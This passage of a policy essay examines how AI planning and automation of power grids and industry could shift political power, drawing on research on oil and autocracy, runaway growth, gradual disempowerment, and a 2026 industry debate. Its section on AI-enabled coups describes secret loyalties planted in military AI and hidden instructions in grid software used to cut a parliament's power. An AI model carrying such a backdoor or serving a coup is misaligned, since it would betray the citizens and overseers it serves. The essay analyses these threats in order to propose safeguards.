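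European law helps utilities somewhat by requiring the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the supplier of any AI model inside it, setting out the information and technical access the provider needs. A utility that turns a general-purpose AI system into a high-risk grid system takes on the legal duties of a provider. The original company normally has to help, but not if it has clearly specified that customers must not put its system to high-risk use. The utility could then have to meet those duties without the technical documents.

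### What the new auditors will examine

On 29 September 2026, the American AI companies Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump, promising more outside scrutiny. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company is to have four layers of control: technical safeguards, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the work.

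The companies later agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December, but Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord creates no common auditor or testing method. Each auditor reports to a committee of the AI company's own board, so a utility may never see the findings unless its contract entitles it to them.

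Coverage is also patchy. The six companies include Google, whose parent company has a project that supplies PJM's application checker, but not Amazon, whose cloud business supplies Duke Energy's agents.

The audits should still be useful to utilities, because the accord includes a specific request that companies prevent their models from breaking into computer systems, and a power grid is an obvious target. But the auditors will examine the AI company's safeguards, not the plans its customers make. If a state regulator wants to know whether a planner tends to leave batteries off the list of options, it will have to order a test itself.

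## Who gains power if machines plan and do the building?

In March 1920, nationalist soldiers seized Berlin and declared a new government. Workers responded with a general strike that cut off the city's electricity, gas and water, and many civil servants refused to cooperate. The coup collapsed within a week. The strikers succeeded because Berlin could not run without them. If machines planned, built and ran the power supply, people would lose one of their strongest ways to pressure a government.

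That power doesn't always protect democracy. In 1974, power station workers in Northern Ireland joined a strike that brought down an elected power-sharing government.

### States that no longer need taxpayers or soldiers

Binder argues that governments have had to answer to their citizens partly because they needed them as taxpayers and soldiers. Rulers funded by oil need their people less and often ignore them, and full automation "could make every state a petrostate". It could also change the balance of power between countries, because a small country with automated arms factories could have more firepower than a populous one without them.

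In *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022) set out the usual explanation of how oil keeps rulers in power. Oil gives the government a large income without the need to tax its people. The government keeps taxes low and spending high, which weakens demands for democracy, and pays the armed forces well so that they will suppress any remaining opposition.

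Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, reviewed the research on the link between oil and a lack of democracy. By then, no country with a high oil income had successfully become a democracy since 1960. But Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, doubted that oil was the cause. Something else, such as a country's earlier history, could explain both its reliance on oil and its lack of democracy. In data going back to 1800, the link disappeared when they allowed for lasting differences between countries.

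In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data and concluded that each side was partly right. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without oil did so more than twice as often. Andersen and Ross attribute the change to governments nationalising their oil industries in the 1970s and beginning to collect profits that foreign companies had kept.

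The 2022 study found that in 33 of 36 countries, the government was more democratic ten years after oil production peaked. After 15 years, democracy scores were about 9 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than the general trend among these oil producers would predict. Other events in the same years could explain some of the rise, although Andersen and colleagues think this unlikely.

The evidence supports a narrower claim than Binder's. Oil mainly helps existing autocracies survive, and Ross found no agreement among studies of its effect on democracies. Some found that oil made democracies more stable, some found no such effect, and others found that it could help bring them down in certain conditions, such as in poorer countries. Denmark had the highest democracy score among the 36 oil producers. Automation might therefore help existing dictatorships last longer without turning democracies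 like Denmark into dictatorships.

Who receives the money also matters. Oil had this effect only after governments took the profits from private companies. If private companies owned the robots, a government would still have to tax those companies, and they might have more influence over it than its voters did. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig likewise warn that concentrated economic power can lead to concentrated political power.

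Automation could also be worse than oil because it could make rulers even less dependent on their people. Oil-rich rulers still need people to serve in their armies and run their ministries, and those people can refuse orders. Oil also eventually runs out, and the government may then have to ask its people for taxes again, whereas an automated industry could keep replacing its own machines.

### Outgrowing everyone else

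A country might also outgrow the rest of the world without going into space. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a speculative note, explains how this might happen. If an economy can turn its output into more robot workers, its growth may speed up as it gets larger. The note uses the formula

Y = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is output at the start, t is time in years and k sets the speed. The growth rate is then proportional to the size of the economy. Suppose one group of countries starts with 60% of world output and grows by 6% a year at first, while the rest of the world starts with 40% and grows by 4%.

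| Year | Larger group's output | Rest of the world's output | Larger group's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |

If both groups had grown at the same constant rate, the larger would still have 60%. The formula gives infinite output before the end of year 17, so it can only describe a limited period.

The leader would need more than half of world output at the start, because the countries left behind could trade with one another and grow as a single group. The United States has about a quarter, so it would need allies, or a large lead in AI that raised its share first.

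The best objection is that rivals could copy the leader, as they could in space. They could, for example, buy one of its robots and take it apart. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would have a strong incentive to help factories in countries such as Germany build robots. Stopping them would take a large government effort, and the companies would lose sales. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replies that leaks would become rarer once AI did all the research, because no human employee would know the secrets. That might protect software, but rivals could still take a robot apart.

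A single company would find it even harder. In Forethought's example, a company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of machinery and has nine months to overtake the $400 trillion that everyone else owns, so its machinery would have to double every month. If it doubled once a year, the company would need almost nine years, which would give governments plenty of time to intervene. Forethought considered this route plausible but unlikely, and later judged it more plausible because AI might be much more capable by then.

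A country or company that was already ahead could also try to make its lead permanent by claiming most of the energy and material in space.

### Seizing a state

A small group could take over a government instead of outgrowing its rivals. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI could help. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obeyed only one person. The leaders of an AI company could build a secret loyalty into systems they sold to the army. Or a few officials could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan, hack computers and design weapons.

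Coups are difficult partly because many people have to go along with them. If a plot needs 20 commanders, and each independently has an 80% chance of obeying, there is about a 1% chance that all 20 obey. If the commanders are 20 copies of the same AI, they will probably all obey or all refuse, so the chance that all 20 obey could be close to 80%.

Anyone who secretly controlled the software that runs a country's power stations could cut off electricity to the country's parliament while keeping their own supporters supplied.

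However, the plotters could succeed this way only after the country had handed its army or essential services to AI. That handover would probably take years and be hard to hide. Legislators could use the time to require human commanders, AI systems that refuse illegal orders, and several suppliers, so that no single company could plant a hidden instruction in every system. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend similar precautions. These could make a coup much harder, but a government that feared a rival's automated army might postpone them.

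### Losing influence without a coup

People could also lose control without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that people influence the economy and the state by voting and choosing what to buy, but also by being needed. Companies have to attract workers, and governments need an educated population to pay taxes. If AI did the work, people would lose the influence that comes from being needed. Their influence as voters and buyers would weaken too, because people without wages have less to spend and politicians would have less reason to listen to them.

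Control could shift to AI systems even if nobody wanted it to. A company that let AI choose its investments might outcompete one that waited for managers to approve each choice, and countries would feel similar pressure from their rivals. Companies could then spend some of their profits from automation on lobbying for laws that favoured more of it.

People might become richer while this happened. A government might collect $80 billion a year from taxes on wages and $20 billion from taxes on company profits. If automation raised the revenue from profits to $400 billion and left the revenue from wages unchanged, workers' share of the total would fall from 80% to about 17%. The government could afford much better services, but a strike would threaten a much smaller share of its budget. In the worst case that Kulveit and colleagues describe, AI systems outcompete people for land and energy until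 many people cannot afford basic goods.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts include the feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out almost all the opposition that could stop it, such as protest and political conflict. Jedlička adds that people act on what they expect, as when customers who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. The expectation of powerful AI could therefore cause upheaval before the AI arrives.

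Local opposition already delays or stops data centres in the United States, which is a strong objection to the idea that people would lose power smoothly and without noticing. It does not show that the opposition would win. People have the most power to resist while the economy needs their work, and they may have lost much of that power by the time the harm is obvious.

### The argument of November 2026

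In November 2026, AI executives argued publicly over whether people should hand decisions to superintelligent AI. According to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, Axios reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees associated with chief executive Dario Amodei believed humanity would and should safely hand over authority. Anthropic replied that Amodei had consistently supported human oversight and that the company trained Claude to preserve it.

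Two rivals had already spoken against giving AI control. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Earlier that month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that offering people a cure for cancer in exchange for their control over the future would be "a terrible sales pitch". The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* quotes both.

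Dario Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces his argument. Supporters of autocracy have claimed for thousands of years that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. Amodei doubts this, but thinks people should not give up self-determination for efficiency even if it were true. He says the same applies to government by AI.

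Amodei distinguishes governing from completing tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He thinks automating larger tasks could bring important advances in energy and other fields, but may be unwise where it would eliminate jobs too quickly or let AI build its successors without supervision.

None of the three executives publicly supports government by AI, and Amodei argues that their products automate tasks to a similar extent. The harder disagreement is over what counts as a task. The Straits Times notes that in February Amodei said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. That fits his distinction between automating tasks and governing if he meant jobs such as driving, but not if he also meant deciding who loses power in a shortage.

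### Is a national energy plan a task?

Under Amodei's distinction, a national energy plan involves both tasks and governing. Calculating how power would flow through a proposed transmission line is a task, and so is finding the cheapest mix of power plants after someone has set the demand, the emissions cap and the permitted technologies. Governing includes deciding which valley to flood, how many hours of blackouts to accept and how much to spend for people living in 2080, because people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about these decisions.

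An AI that produced the complete plan would therefore make some governing decisions unless people settled those questions first, and they can't settle them all in advance. SunZia's developers had to find a route that met the requirements of both a missile range and a wildlife refuge. Few people would have thought to include that conflict in an objective at the start. An AI planner would have to recognise such conflicts and stop to ask people how to resolve them.

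An official who always accepts the AI's answer has also handed over the decision, even if the law still requires a human signature.

### Owning the machines

If most income came from machines, people could keep some economic power by owning them. A reader of MacAskill's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* quotes a Foresight Institute proposal for public funds that would own shares in robots and automated factories and pay citizens dividends.

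A government that owned the robots would be in a position much like that of one that owns the oil. Andersen and Ross found a link between oil and autocracy only in the period after governments took control of the profits. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people who live on state payments lose influence over the state and become easier for it to influence.

Paying dividends directly to people helps only if the government cannot easily stop the payments. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, but in 2016 the governor vetoed about half of it. Giving people their own shares would be safer, though many might sell them, and a few rich buyers could end up owning most of the machines.

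Dividends would also slow growth, because they would leave less output to reinvest.

### Rival planners and local vetoes

Competition between AI planners would limit how much any one owner could control. AI leaders disagree over whether it is safer to spread powerful AI or contain it, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). If three companies ran the grids of three regions, a hidden instruction in one company's AI would be less likely to black out the whole country. But the companies would need to use different AI models, since they would all share the faults of a common one.

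Separate planners can cost more than a single one. Suppose three regions each keep 1 gigawatt of gas plants in reserve in case their largest power station fails. A single planner could protect all three with 1 gigawatt in total, as long as two stations rarely failed together. At $80 a year per kilowatt, the price in the earlier example, separate reserves would cost an extra $160 million a year. The regions could share reserves, as neighbouring grids often do, but a failure in one could then affect the others. Competition might also encourage each company to remove human checks that slowed it down.

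Local vetoes do not depend on whether the economy needs people's work, so they could survive full automation as long as someone enforced the law. Their main drawback is blocked projects. If a transmission line crosses 20 counties and each independently has a 95% chance of agreeing, all 20 agree only about 36% of the time. The last county to decide can also demand a very high price. If one place refuses a project, the developer may move it to a poorer place that is less able to object.

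A veto over where the line goes, but not over whether it is built, would block fewer projects. It would also give less protection to people who oppose the line for reasons unrelated to its route.

### Intelsat and institutions that expire

MacAskill, a philosopher, proposes that major new institutions for governing powerful AI should be temporary and continue only if their members vote to reauthorise them. His example is Intelsat, a US-led international project that built the first global communications satellite network.

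Countries created Intelsat in 1964 under interim agreements. Negotiations over permanent ones began in 1969, and the new agreements took effect in 1973. MacAskill thinks the temporary terms helped persuade other countries to join. Those countries had good reason to want a second negotiation, because the American member started with about 61% of the votes. The permanent agreements capped each member's vote at 40%.

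The interim agreements stayed in force until the permanent ones replaced them. This kept the satellites working, but it also let the United States keep its advantage for as long as the talks continued. An AI planner's authority could instead end on a fixed date, which would put more pressure on whoever wanted to extend it. A country would then need a fallback, such as a human team that could maintain the grid and finish existing projects but not start new ones.

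Other countries could bargain with the United States because a global satellite network needed ground stations and telephone traffic outside America. The owner of a fully automated industry might need nothing from anyone else, and so could ignore a vote against renewal. Governments would therefore have to set up the vote and a way to enforce it while the owner still depended on other people.

A nine-year wait for permanent rules was acceptable for satellites, but an industry that doubled every year would be 512 times as large after that time. It would make more sense for a planner's authority to expire after a set amount of growth, such as each doubling of the capacity it controlled, than after a set number of years.

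Renewal can also become routine. The US Congress put a four-year limit on several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001, but renewed them repeatedly before they lapsed in 2020.

Expiry dates on a planner's authority could also make long projects more expensive. A bank might charge more for a dam loan if the planner that approved the dam could lose its authority in ten years. On a 30-year loan of $1 billion, raising the interest rate from 7% to 9% adds about $17 million to the yearly payments. A government could avoid much of this cost by guaranteeing contracts the planner had already signed and letting only its power to sign new ones expire. The planner's owner might rush to sign as many as possible before the deadline, so the law would also need to limit how much the planner could commit each year.
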